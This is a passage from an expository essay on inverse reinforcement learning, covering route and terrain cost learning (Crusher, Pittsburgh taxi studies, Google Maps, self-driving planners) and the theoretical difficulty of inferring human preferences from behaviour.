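The planner cannot reproduce some human routes, whatever costs it uses. Suppose a driver crosses 12 squares of identical grass where 10 would do. No cost for grass gives the longer route a lower total cost, but the two extra squares lower the cost of grass in every round. In time this can make the vehicle too willing to cross grass. Silver and colleagues fixed the problem by giving the two routes equal total weight. The upward adjustment from the planner's route is then 10/10 and the downward adjustment from the driver's route is 12/12, so they cancel.

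In their tests, this correction made little difference when a computer generated the routes from a known cost function, because every route was already optimal, but it improved the results significantly when people drew the routes. This suggests that even experts doing a familiar task act suboptimally often enough to distort what an algorithm learns from them.

Smaller errors need a different correction. A driver who passes slightly too close to a tree makes trees look less dangerous, so the researchers treated each demonstration as a corridor that contains the best route and let the algorithm choose the path with the lowest total penalty inside it. In one example, this tripled the average penalty for trees. A narrow corridor improved performance on test routes, but a wide one smoothed away useful information.

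A driver may also change plans. Someone who enters a dead end and backs out did not intend to take that route, but the recording contains only the path. The researchers removed moments that fitted badly with the rest of the same drive. In one test, removing about 10% of the moments slightly reduced the loss on new routes, from 0.596 to 0.582.

These corrections work on errors that are visible in the route or conflict with the driver's other choices. They miss consistent habits, such as always giving bushes more room than necessary, just as a sag in every one of the helicopter pilot's loops would have gone undetected. The filter can also remove good driving. If an operator swerves around a bird's nest that the sensors cannot detect, the swerve will look like an error and the filter may discard it. Silver and colleagues recognised this risk and suggested that a specialist examine the discarded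 moments, since they may show that the system needs a new feature. This is sensible engineering for Crusher. A machine that was learning human values would need a similar review, because some of the moments its filter discarded might be the most important ones.

### Footsteps for a four-legged robot

*Learning to Search* also applies LEARCH to LittleDog, a small four-legged robot. The researchers guided it over rough ground by remote control and recorded where it placed its feet. The algorithm learned a cost for each possible next step from the shape of the ground and from features of the robot's stance, such as how far it had to stretch and how stable it would be. A simple planner then chose the lowest-cost position for the next foot from 961 candidates.

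On test examples, Ratliff and colleagues found that the planner favored cracks in the terrain, as the expert did, because they gave secure footholds. They also predicted a series of steps across rough and flat ground. These results show that the method can be useful for a very different machine, but they are weaker evidence than Crusher's trials. Although the demonstrations came from a physical robot, the reported results are predicted footsteps and don't show whether the robot could walk on them. The researchers also fixed the order in which the feet moved.

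### A goal chosen by people

Crusher's trials tested learned costs with real sensors, on ground the demonstrators had never driven over, and against a serious hand-tuned alternative. *Learning for Autonomous Navigation* (Bagnell, Bradley and colleagues, 2010) describes the task as getting from one point to another safely in the least time, through a series of waypoints 0.2 to 2 kilometres apart. People chose those waypoints, so the trials did not test whether an algorithm could find out where a driver wanted to go.

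The algorithm also needed to know the goal during learning, because it could compare the planner's route with the expert's only if both ended in the same place. Suppose a driver stops at the edge of a wood. The stop suggests that the wood is very costly to cross if the goal was on the far side, but it is no evidence about the wood if the driver had already reached the goal. If the goal were unknown, the learner would have to infer both the goal and the costs from the same behaviour.

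The goal can also be broader than reaching a point on a map. In 2006, Ratliff and colleagues drew one route that followed a road and another that stayed hidden among trees. From a single example of each, the planner learned to follow roads or keep under cover in a different part of the map. This is useful to engineers, who can change the vehicle's behaviour by drawing a new route. But the person who drew the second route presumably wanted to avoid being seen, whereas the planner learned to prefer ground near trees, and would drive towards the trees even if the observers were in them.

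Silver's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preference Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots in Complex Domains* (2010), extended the work from terrain to driving styles and manoeuvres. "Preference models" is a reasonable term for choices of this kind, but comparing routes to the same goal cannot reveal how much the driver wants to reach it. Adding 100 penalty points to every route doesn't change which route has the fewest, so the same demonstrations fit both a driver on an urgent rescue and one on a Sunday trip. If the only way forward ran through a farmer's crops, the second driver might turn back, whereas Crusher's planner would look for the lowest-penalty route through them.

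## Recorded behaviour: predicting the routes of taxi drivers

Crusher's operators drove to teach the vehicle, whereas taxi drivers with a GPS logger on board are doing their jobs. The taxi records are therefore closer to the everyday behaviour from which a machine would have to learn human values. They are also less consistent, since a driver may take the bridge on Monday and the tunnel on Tuesday between the same two places. No set of costs can give each route a lower total cost than the other, so maximum margin planning, which looks for costs that make the recorded route the lowest-cost one, can only find a compromise.

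In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) described a method that gives every possible route a probability. They tested it on more than 100,000 miles of taxi driving in Pittsburgh. Engineers at Google and at two self-driving vehicle companies later built on the method.

### The least committed distribution

Like Abbeel and Ng, Ziebart and colleagues wanted a model whose feature totals match those of the person it imitates. Matching alone allows strange results. A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by driving in circles for 136 miles and crossing 12 bridges on one trip, then avoiding interstates and bridges on all the others.

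The maximum entropy rule excludes this. Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. It is highest when all routes are equally likely and zero when one route is certain. Among all the distributions that match the observed totals, the rule selects the one with the highest entropy, which favours particular routes no more than the match requires. In symbols, it maximises

−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ)

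where ζ is a route and P(ζ) is its probability. The probabilities must add up to 1, and the expected feature totals, Σ P(ζ)f(ζ), must equal the observed ones. The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier to each requirement, here w for the features and λ for the sum, and set the derivative for each route to zero:

−log P(ζ) − 1 − w·f(ζ) − λ = 0

Rearranging gives

P(ζ) = exp(−w·f(ζ)) / Z

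where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If w·f(ζ) is the cost of the route, then P(route) is proportional to exp(−cost). Routes with equal costs are equally likely, and each extra point of cost divides a route's probability by about 2.7.

This derivation does not require drivers to maximise a reward. The weights are the multipliers that make the totals match, and the resulting formula could also describe a driver who prefers routes with higher rewards but does not always take the best one. The weights can therefore be read as a description of what drivers want or as a statistical summary of what they did.

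To find the weights, the algorithm maximises the probability of the recorded trips. In terms of rewards instead of costs, the gradient is

observed feature totals − expected feature totals

As in maximum margin planning, the algorithm raises the cost of any feature that the model uses too much.

### Two routes

Suppose a driver can choose between route A, which takes 10 minutes and has 4 turns, and route B, which takes 12 minutes and has no turns. The current penalties are 0.5 per minute and 0.4 per turn.

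| Route | Minutes | Turns | Cost | exp(−cost) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 6.6 | 0.00136 | 35% |
| B | 12 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.00248 | 65% |

Suppose the driver took B on 80% of the recorded trips. These trips average 11.6 minutes and 0.8 turns, while the model predicts about 11.3 minutes and 1.4 turns. The algorithm slightly lowers the penalty for each minute and raises the penalty for each turn, and repeats this until the averages match.

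Many pairs of costs produce that agreement. The model gives B a probability of 80% with costs of 0.5 per minute and about 0.6 per turn, and also with 0 per minute and about 0.35 per turn, which describes a driver who doesn't care about time. The entropy rule determines the probabilities of the two routes but not the costs behind them. Other trips can distinguish between the two pairs. If a three-minute detour avoids a single turn, a driver with the first pair of costs would take it about 29% of the time, and a driver with the second about 59%.

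The overall size of the costs also matters here, though it did not for the commuter who always took the best route. Doubling both costs in the table raises the probability of B from 65% to 77%. Large costs may mean that the driver has strong preferences, that the driver is consistent, or that the feature list includes most of what affects the choice.

A city has far too many routes to list, so the algorithm calculates the expected totals without listing them:

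1. Starting at the destination and working backwards, it gives each road a score that sums exp(−cost) over all the ways to finish the trip from there.
2. At each junction, it divides the probability among the available roads in proportion to their scores.
3. Starting from the origin and working forwards, it calculates how often the model would use each road.
4. It multiplies these frequencies by the roads' features and adds up the results.

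### The Pittsburgh study

The researchers recruited 25 Yellow Cab drivers and logged their positions for 12 weeks, collecting more than 3,000 hours of driving. They matched the GPS readings to a map with over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible moves between them. They split the record into about 13,000 trips, ending a trip wherever the driver stopped for long enough. After discarding roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too circular, they used 20% of the rest for training and 80%, or 7,403 trips, for testing.

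Each road segment had features for its type, speed, number of lanes and the turn that led to it. A route's features were 22 totals, covering the miles driven on each kind of road and the number of turns of each kind. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that the weights were the same for every destination, so they could learn a single set from all the trips. To save time, they also limited the choice to a fixed set of reasonably good routes.

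For each test trip, the models received the origin and the destination and had to predict the route between them.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% of the distance shared | Average log probability of the real route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based model | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
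| Action-based model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The action-based model assigns probabilities to the turns at each junction separately, based on the best route each turn leads to, and this can distort the probabilities of whole routes. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The model splits the probability evenly between the two first roads, so the lone route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. On the return trip, where the roads branch differently, the split changes. Maximum entropy IRL gives each route a third in both directions. The gap in log probability means that, on a typical trip, maximum entropy IRL gave the driver's real route almost three times the probability that the action-based model did.

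Maximum entropy IRL beat every rival, and the differences were statistically significant. But simply choosing the fastest route matched 43% of trips, and the lead over the best IRL rival was about two percentage points. Taxi routes are predictable largely because drivers want to reach their destination quickly, and the researchers built much of this into each model by giving it the destination and a map.

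### PROCAB

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* used the same drivers to test a navigation system called PROCAB, short for "Probabilistically Reasoning from Observed Context-Aware Behavior". The system used maximum entropy IRL with added features for the time of day, the day of the week, and reports of accidents, congestion and closures, which the researchers collected from Yahoo every 15 minutes. They also gave each road segment its own weight to cover anything the other features missed, with a penalty to stop the model from memorising the training trips. This time they trained on 80% of the trips and tested on 20%.

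| Test | Best rival | Rival's result | PROCAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn predicted correctly | Counts of earlier turns | 86.2% | 93.2% |
| Route distance matched | Fastest route | 72.5% | 82.6% |
| Trips with at least 90% of the distance matched | Fastest route | 44.0% | 61.0% |
| Error in destination after 10% of the trip | Predestination | 7.74 km | 6.70 km |
| Error in destination after 60% of the trip | Predestination | 4.46 km | 4.70 km |
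| Error in destination after 90% of the trip | Predestination | 3.69 km | 3.32 km |

The turn test, which covered 55,725 decisions, is the best evidence in either paper for learning costs instead of copying actions. The rival methods looked up what drivers had done before at the same junction, either after the same recent roads or on the way to the same area. Matching past cases in more detail, which should have helped, left too few of them to count. When the researchers divided the map into smaller destination areas, one method's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 59.3%. PROCAB could use the exact destination because it had learned costs for roads, which apply wherever the driver is going. Even without the traffic reports and times of day, it predicted 91.0% of turns correctly.

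PROCAB uses the model in reverse to predict a driver's destination from the route so far. Suppose a driver has covered a stretch of road that cost 5 points. The lowest-cost route from the start to the airport costs 10 points, and the driver still has at least 6 points to go, so reaching the airport this way adds at least 1 point. The lowest-cost route to the stadium costs 8 points, and the driver still has at least 7 to go, so reaching the stadium adds at least 4. If we count only the lowest-cost routes and assume the two destinations were equally likely at the start, the airport is now e³, or about 20, times as likely as the stadium. The full calculation sums over all routes and accounts for how often drivers go to each place.

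Crusher's learning algorithm needed the goal in advance. PROCAB's did too during training, when it used the end of each recorded trip as the goal. It could infer an unknown destination only after it had learned drivers' route preferences. PROCAB predicted destinations slightly better than Predestination, an earlier system by Krumm and Horvitz that assumes drivers take efficient routes, but for part of the trip it had no lead. The comparison also used a simpler version of Predestination than the original.

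In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues then applied the method to daily life, modelling how 12,248 people in the American Time Use Survey spent a day across 18 classes of activity. They measured each model by how many bits of information it needed to describe a person's day, with fewer bits meaning better prediction. Random guessing took 1,200.9 bits, a simple model based on the previous activity took 122.6, and their method took 118.3. That was a 3.5% improvement over the simple model, with the added information of the time of day and the person's age and gender. They called these experiments preliminary, but the method lost most of the advantage it had in predicting driving, and a day, unlike a drive, has no single destination.

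### What a correct prediction can show

The Pittsburgh models were tested on trips outside the training data, so they could not succeed by simple memorisation. They had to find routes between new pairs of places, and would have scored poorly if their weights had badly misrepresented the drivers' trade-offs. This is stronger evidence than Abbeel and Ng had from the simulated highway, where they compared the learned driving with the same two minutes of driving it was learned from.

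The test trips, however, came from the same 25 people, in the same city, during the same weeks. Like the commuter's ordinary days, they can't distinguish between explanations whose predictions differ only when conditions change, such as when a road gets a new toll.

Some trips are also too easy to predict to show which models are better. Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, studied taxis in Shanghai and found that around 80% of drivers took the shortest path on trips of fewer than 15 road segments. The models they tried did about equally well on these trips, so they removed the short trips and kept 24,470 longer ones. On those, their IRL model predicted routes better than both standard transport models and two methods that learned to copy drivers without learning a usable reward. It kept its advantage for destinations missing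 from the training data.

Predictions can also improve without any better account of the driver's aims. Ratliff, Ziebart and colleagues (2009), in *Inverse Optimal Heuristic Control for Imitation Learning*, returned to the Pittsburgh data and added two facts to a model of turns: whether the driver had already used a road on this trip, and whether the road led to a junction the driver had already passed. These facts cut the error rate by about 18%. The researchers added them alongside the road costs, and they worked like behavioural cloning. The improvement is useful to an engineer who wants to predict where the taxi will turn, but it shows very little about what the driver values.

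### Are the weights preferences?

Ziebart and colleagues converted their learned weights into seconds, using an interstate driven at 65 miles per hour as the standard. The model penalised turns and small roads. It also added 1.4 seconds for every road segment, however short, which discouraged routes made up of many small segments. This weight would be useful for prediction whether it arose because drivers dislike such routes, because they lose time at the junctions between segments, or because the map divides some roads more finely than others.

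Knowledge is harder to separate from preference. The Pittsburgh drivers had between one month and 40 years of experience. A new driver may stay on the main roads because she doesn't know the back streets, and the model will infer that she dislikes them. In a survey, the drivers rated accidents and construction as the strongest influences on their routes. But if a driver hasn't heard about an accident and drives into the queue, a model given the traffic report will infer that he didn't mind the delay much. Ziebart and colleagues acknowledged that drivers may act on different information from the observer's, and treated this as one source of randomness in drivers' behaviour. But a driver who doesn't know about a shortcut will miss it every time, so the error isn't random. Rawat and Rust treat beliefs as something to infer alongside preferences.

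Habit has a similar effect. If a driver always takes the same bridge because he did so in his first week, the model can assign that bridge a low cost, since each road segment has its own cost.

A taxi's route can also reflect its passenger's preferences. When a passenger says "take the tunnel, I hate the bridge", the GPS trace records that preference as if it were the driver's. When the taxi is empty, the driver may be cruising for customers with no destination, and wherever he stops is treated as the goal of the trip. The Pittsburgh papers do not separate trips with passengers from trips without them. Zhao and Liang kept only trips with passengers because these had a well-defined destination, but this gives passengers' wishes more influence on the data.

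Fares also affect which route a driver takes. Suppose a driver values her time at 50 cents a minute, and a longer route adds four minutes to the trip and $3 to the metered fare. She gains $3 and loses $2 worth of time, so she takes the longer route. If the city introduces a flat fare, she would lose the $2 worth of time and gain nothing, so she takes the shorter route. Her preferences for money and time haven't changed, but a model with no feature for fares will infer opposite route preferences from the two periods. A model trained on the metered trips may attribute her choice to a liking for whatever kind of road the longer route uses, and keep predicting that route after the fares change.

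The researchers could also have learned weights for each of the 25 taxi drivers separately, but they pooled the trips, so the published weights may not describe any driver in particular. Route choices varied in a separate survey for *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, in which 21 students chose among seven routes for a familiar trip in six situations, such as rush hour or after snow. No more than eight students chose the same route in any situation. Six students kept to one route throughout, 11 used two, and four used three. PROCAB's inventors wrote that the model does not understand that one route is more stressful than another, but learns to imitate the driver's avoidance of the more stressful route.

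### Google's world-scale model

The largest published application of IRL is in route planning. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, a 2024 paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues describe a model of the world's road network with about 200 million states. They trained it on 110 million trips and tested it on 10 million, all from the same two-week period. The final reward model has 360 million parameters, most of them separate adjustments for individual stretches of road.

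The main measure was how often the suggested route exactly matched the traveller's real route. Worldwide, the fastest route did so on 38.9% of car trips. Hand-tuned penalties for U-turns, unpaved roads and the like raised this to 42.8%, and the learned rewards raised it to 49.6%, a relative improvement of 15.9% over the hand-tuned system. For two-wheelers such as scooters and mopeds, the relative improvement was 24.1%, though Barnes and colleagues could measure this only in a smaller set of cities.

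*World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) explains how a model of this size can answer requests quickly. Google calculates and stores the reward for every road in advance, and an ordinary search algorithm then finds the best route for each request. This works because the learned rewards stay the same when the destination changes, as they did in Pittsburgh.

The team also introduced a new algorithm, which considers all routes for the next few steps and then follows only the best one. It trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL, the 2008 method, but was only slightly more accurate. In nine test cities, with the most flexible reward model, it matched 50.3% of car trips exactly, compared with 50.1% for maximum entropy IRL. With a simple weighted sum of features as the reward, maximum entropy IRL matched only 45.2%, so most of the progress since Pittsburgh in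 this comparison came from letting the reward take more complicated forms, including a separate value for each road.

Some of those separate values have little to do with preference. In Nottingham, Google's map marked a useful road as private because it had a gate. The gate is almost never closed and people regularly drove through it, so the model learned a large positive reward for that stretch, which cancelled the map's error. In Spokane, the map showed a road as open to cars when plastic posts blocked it, and the model learned a large negative reward there. These corrections help people who use the map, but they would seriously mislead anyone who read the rewards as a list of what drivers like. Barnes and colleagues acknowledged that even after careful filtering, the model will learn some rewards that "do not reflect users' true latent preferences".

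Another complication is that Google recorded the training trips in the app's navigation mode, while the app was already suggesting a route. A traveller who follows the suggestion out of trust or convenience adds a trip that favours the old system's route, even if she would have chosen another on her own. Exact matches may therefore partly measure how willing people are to follow directions.

The weights also vary from place to place. When Barnes and colleagues tested a model from one region in another, accuracy usually fell. A model trained in Barcelona did 9.1% worse in Syracuse than Syracuse's own model, although one trained in Nottingham did 0.4% better in Barcelona than the local one. Drivers in different cities may want different things, or the same features may stand for different conditions. For example, a narrow street in an old city centre can have the same number of lanes as one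 in an American suburb but be very different to drive on.

Transport researchers have continued to develop such models. Many start from the recursive logit, an economic model that treats a route as a series of road choices. Zhao and Liang point out that it is closely related to maximum entropy IRL. In their own model, the reward for a road also depends on the destination, through features such as the length of the shortest remaining path. This helped the model learn, but a reward that includes the remaining distance partly encodes a plan for reaching the destination, so it is harder to interpret as a preference for certain roads. By 2026 the field was large enough for a review, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026). *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) treats IRL as one of several learned baselines,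 along with models that predict a sequence of roads directly.

### Rewards for automated driving

IRL has also been used to learn how to drive along a route. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), at the self-driving car company Motional, presented DriveIRL, which they described as the first learned planner to use IRL to drive a car in dense city traffic. The system proposes a varied set of short paths, removes unsafe ones with a simple filter, and uses a learned score to choose among the rest. The researchers trained the score with maximum entropy IRL on more than 500 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas.

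DriveIRL's successor combines a hand-written reward with a learned score. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) write in *TreeIRL* that DriveIRL drove comfortably but its safety driver had to take over several times. Their system first uses a search algorithm to find promising ways to speed up, slow down or stop over the next eight seconds. The engineers wrote the reward for this search by hand, with penalties for collisions, following too closely, harsh braking and departing from the speed limit. The system then uses a score trained on 1,360 hours of expert driving to pick the candidate that looks most human. The probability formula is the same as Pittsburgh's, with the score replacing the negative cost.

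Tomov and colleagues drove the system for more than 500 miles on public roads around Las Vegas and tested it in over 7,000 simulated scenarios. It achieved the best overall balance of safety, progress, comfort and resemblance to human driving among the planners they compared. They credit the search mainly with safety and progress, and the learned score mainly with comfort, although each also helped with the other's part. The system controlled only the car's speed along a given lane.

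Even eight seconds was rather long for learning, because a human driver may pull away when a light turns green, which nobody could have predicted a few seconds earlier. Tomov and colleagues therefore gave less weight to the later part of each human trajectory when they decided which candidate should get the best score.

Drew Bagnell, a co-author of the Pittsburgh papers, later joined Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, describes a similar design. Many times a second, the truck's software proposes a range of manoeuvres and ranks them with a reward learned from expert drivers. Bagnell names maximum entropy IRL and LEARCH, the method behind Crusher's maps, as the core techniques. He uses "alignment" to mean that the AI does what people want, and he does not rely on demonstrations alone to achieve it. Staff label simulated situations that are too rare for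 expert drivers to have met, and engineers write some rules directly, such as stopping at red lights. Bagnell notes that expert demonstrations of handling wrong-way traffic on an interstate may not exist, or may be wrong because the experts had never faced the situation.

These trucks are now a commercial product. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora's vehicles had driven 440,000 miles autonomously by June 2026, and that a freight carrier had agreed to buy 500 trucks that use Aurora's system. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that the manufacturer Roush aims to be producing trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026. The mileage is good evidence that the whole system works, including its sensors, search and written rules, but it can't show how much the learned reward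 contributes. Bagnell's description of the design is also two years older than these figures.

Researchers are also trying to learn what individual drivers want. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes one project that infers personal cost functions while the car is in use, and another that refines its safety limits whenever the user takes over the controls. *SocialTraj* (2025) comes closer to human values in the ordinary sense, using maximum entropy IRL to estimate a driver's social orientation from the car's recorded path. Social orientation is an angle that represents the balance between concern for oneself and for others. The estimate may well help to predict whether the driver will let another car merge, but it may not show how considerate the driver is, because a driver may also leave a large gap out of nervousness or while looking for a house number.

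## Theory: why short tasks, expert demonstrators and chosen features make the inference easier

A system that is learning a driver's values has to distinguish whether she leaves a gap out of kindness or nerves, while a system that only forecasts whether she will leave one can ignore the reason. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build their analysis on a similar distinction between imitation, where any reward that helps reproduce the behaviour is acceptable, and preference elicitation, where a wrong reward is a failure even if it produces perfect driving.

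The highway, helicopter and Crusher projects used demonstrations for imitation, while value learning uses them to infer what people prefer. Inferring preferences requires ruling out many more explanations of the same behaviour. In these early projects, short tasks, skilled demonstrators and features chosen by engineers had already excluded most of those explanations.

### Short tasks

Steinhardt and Evans, two AI researchers who consider IRL a promising route to value learning, describe a person who does a dull task for 99 days in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys dull work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could get every day right, but if it wrongly predicts that the person will take two days off, it scores 98%. An algorithm that selects for accuracy will then choose the first model, which is wrong about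 what the person wants.

The mistake shows up when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears on day 30, the person will take it, but the more accurate model predicts another 69 days of dull work. A machine that used this model to help the person might even look for more dull work to offer.

If the whole task had taken two days, the same model would have been wrong half the time. A helicopter loop takes seconds, and the Pittsburgh researchers ended each recorded taxi trip where the driver stopped, so their recordings included both the effort and the outcome it was aimed at.

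Steinhardt and Evans agree that it is reasonable to think a detailed enough model might detect the goal in their example long before day 100, because someone studying for an exam reads differently from someone reading for pleasure. But they point out that language researchers once had a similar expectation. The researchers expected models built on the grammatical structure of sentences to predict the next word better than models that treated a sentence as a string of words, and the grammatical models did worse. This is only an analogy, and a model with richer data may well detect the difference in reading. Even then, if detecting the goal improves few predictions, a small error elsewhere in the model can cancel the benefit.

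The data for long plans are also harder to get. Internet companies mostly hold short records of many people, which make it hard to work out what individuals are doing. For example, if a candidate's support rises by 2 points in a poll of new respondents after a speech, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her and 4% away. Some companies do follow the same people for years, but only online. They may record a student reading course notes every evening, like the first 99 days in the earlier example, but not the exam or internship that followed, which corresponds to the hundredth.

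A long horizon also gives people time to procrastinate. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and waits until the last day. Finishing early is very slightly better than finishing late, so a perfectly rational person would either do the work on day 1 or never do it. One of the two versions of IRL they ran on her choices assumed that Alice acts optimally apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort of writing it. When she wrote it on day 9, the algorithm attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of how much she valued the paper returned to roughly where it had started.

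The other version allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly at first and more slowly as the delay grows. This version never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

A calculation shows how hyperbolic discounting produces Alice's behaviour. Suppose anything t days away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its full value. Writing the paper takes 1 point of effort, and she gets 2.2 points the day after she finishes.

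| Plan | Effort | Reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write it today | −1 | 2.2 / 2 = 1.10 | 0.10 |
| Write it tomorrow | −1 / 2 = −0.50 | 2.2 / 3 = 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Never write it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Although the paper was always worth more than twice the effort, every morning writing it tomorrow looks better than writing it today, so she waits. On the last day she can't put it off any longer, and she writes it because 0.10 is better than 0. A pilot halfway through a loop can't put off the second half, so engineers can safely assume that he isn't procrastinating.

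### Expert demonstrators

Steinhardt and Evans could interpret Alice's behaviour because they knew which bias to allow for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without knowing how a person departs from rationality. They describe a person as a pair, (p, R). R is the reward function, and p is the planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, with all its biases and mistakes. If π is the person's policy, then

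p(R) = π

The observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as possible by assuming the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

A driver is on her way home along a motorway. Her usual turn would get her home in 10 minutes, and the next one in 16. She drives past the usual turn whenever her phone is ringing and takes it otherwise. The table gives four explanations.

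| What she wants (R) | How she chooses (p) | What a machine that served this wish would do |
|---|---|---|
| To get home soon | Takes the best option, but gets distracted when the phone rings | Remind her about the turn |
| To get home soon, unless the phone rings, when she wants time in the car to talk | Always takes the best option | Leave her alone |
| To get home as late as possible | Takes the worst option, but gets distracted when the phone rings | Keep her on the road all night |
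| Nothing in particular | Drives this way whatever she wants | Anything |

All four explanations predict every trip correctly, so recording more trips will not help us choose between them. The first is natural and the second is plausible. We know the last two are absurd from our experience of people, not from the recordings.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner like the one in the last row, which produces the behaviour whatever the reward. They also used an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine decides to do, some reward function that fits the evidence would make its loss at least half the greatest possible loss.

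Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair of reward and planner by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and found that choosing the simplest pair does not solve the problem. A programmer can turn the first explanation into the third by adding two minus signs, one to the reward and one to the planner. The two programs are almost equally long, so preferring shorter programs cannot distinguish a driver who wants to get home from one who wants to stay out.

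Some useless explanations are also about as short as possible. Any pair of reward function and planner has to generate the driver's behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. One pair that comes close to this limit combines a reward function that gives her 1 point for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else with a planner that takes the most points available at each moment. This pair implies that she drives past the turn because she wants to.

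A sensible explanation needs further information about which of her actions were mistakes and how serious they were. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that it will be longer than the reversed one. As evidence, they note that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, and that one person's judgements can change with the order of the questions. They add that thousands of years of thought about human rationality have not produced a simple rule for separating aims from errors. Their results also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right answer is a single character. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed explanation is still about as simple as the sensible one.

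Changing the driver's circumstances may not settle the matter either. Suppose researchers install a spoken reminder, and she then takes the turn even when the phone is ringing. This suggests that she had been distracted, but it also fits a modified version of the second explanation, in which she wants time to talk when the phone rings unless a voice is telling her to turn. Most people would reject that version as contrived, and they would probably be right, but their judgment would rest on a belief about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a belief a normative assumption and argue that observation alone cannot supply it.

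Engineers who choose an expert demonstrator make an assumption of this kind. By assuming that the pilot flies almost optimally apart from random errors, they fix p in advance, and the algorithm only has to find R. This was reasonable at Stanford, where the pilot had practised the manoeuvres and the researchers could recognise a bad attempt. Experts also tend to know the relevant facts about their task, so an algorithm is less likely to mistake ignorance for preference, as it could with a new taxi driver who didn't know the back streets. A person choosing a career or a pension may lack far more information, and no observer can say how close to optimal the choice is.

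Christiano, one of the researchers behind the backflip experiment, described a related difficulty in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano called this the easy version of the problem because it removes all practical obstacles, but he argued that it was still far from solved.

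Christiano's main reason was that a machine needs a model of human error to do better than the people it learns from. A perfectly accurate model of a person's behaviour would let the machine copy the person, mistakes included, but would not show which parts of the behaviour to drop. The error models in use were mostly very simple, such as random choice with a bias towards better actions. Training on more data would not improve them in the right way, since a model can become more accurate without separating the good part of a decision from the bad part. He thought that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would probably be as hard as describing human behaviour completely.

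He accepted that the method works in narrow domains, where people behave almost rationally and a simple error model is about right. He wrote that it can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies. This is an unproven judgement, but it fits the record well. The robotics researchers did not have to solve the general problem, because they worked on tasks where a rough solution was available.

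Steinhardt and Evans describe a case where predicting someone's choices, even in a very wide range of situations, would not be enough to learn their values. Bob is a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if there were a treatment that always worked. He may be in denial about the risks, or he may believe that he would start again anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his choices in many imagined situations, yet a machine meant to help Bob should not offer him cigarettes at random moments. People who know about addiction can see this, but they draw on more than Bob's choices.

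### Chosen features

A short list of features makes learning easier because it leaves fewer reward functions to choose from. But when something the person cares about is missing from the list, as the school was for the commuter, the algorithm assigns the weight of the missing feature to whichever listed feature tends to occur with it.

Suppose a driver dislikes delay and streets crowded with pedestrians. Her true reward is −1 for each minute and −0.1 for each pedestrian. The engineers have chosen minutes and pedestrian crossings as features, but not pedestrians. In her home town, every crossing has about 20 people near it, and there are very few elsewhere. The algorithm can therefore fit her behaviour perfectly with −1 for each minute and −2 for each crossing. The table shows what happens when a car uses these weights in her home town and in a new one.

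| Route | Minutes | Crossings | Pedestrians | True total | Learned total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home: high street | 10 | 2 | 40 | −14 | −14 |
| Home: bypass | 13 | 0 | 0 | −13 | −13 |
| New town: market street | 10 | 0 | 60 | −16 | −10 |
| New town: industrial estate | 12 | 3 | 0 | −12 | −18 |

At home, the learned totals are exactly right, and the car takes the bypass as the driver would. In the new town, it drives through the crowded market to avoid three empty crossings.

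In general, if the missing feature m is always a times the listed feature c on the training roads, then

w_t·t + w_m·m = w_t·t + (a·w_m)·c

where t is the time in minutes and each w is a true weight. Here a is 20 and w_m is −0.1, which gives the learned weight of −2. If the driver also dislikes stopping at crossings, the algorithm will add the two dislikes together, and nothing in the data from home can separate them.

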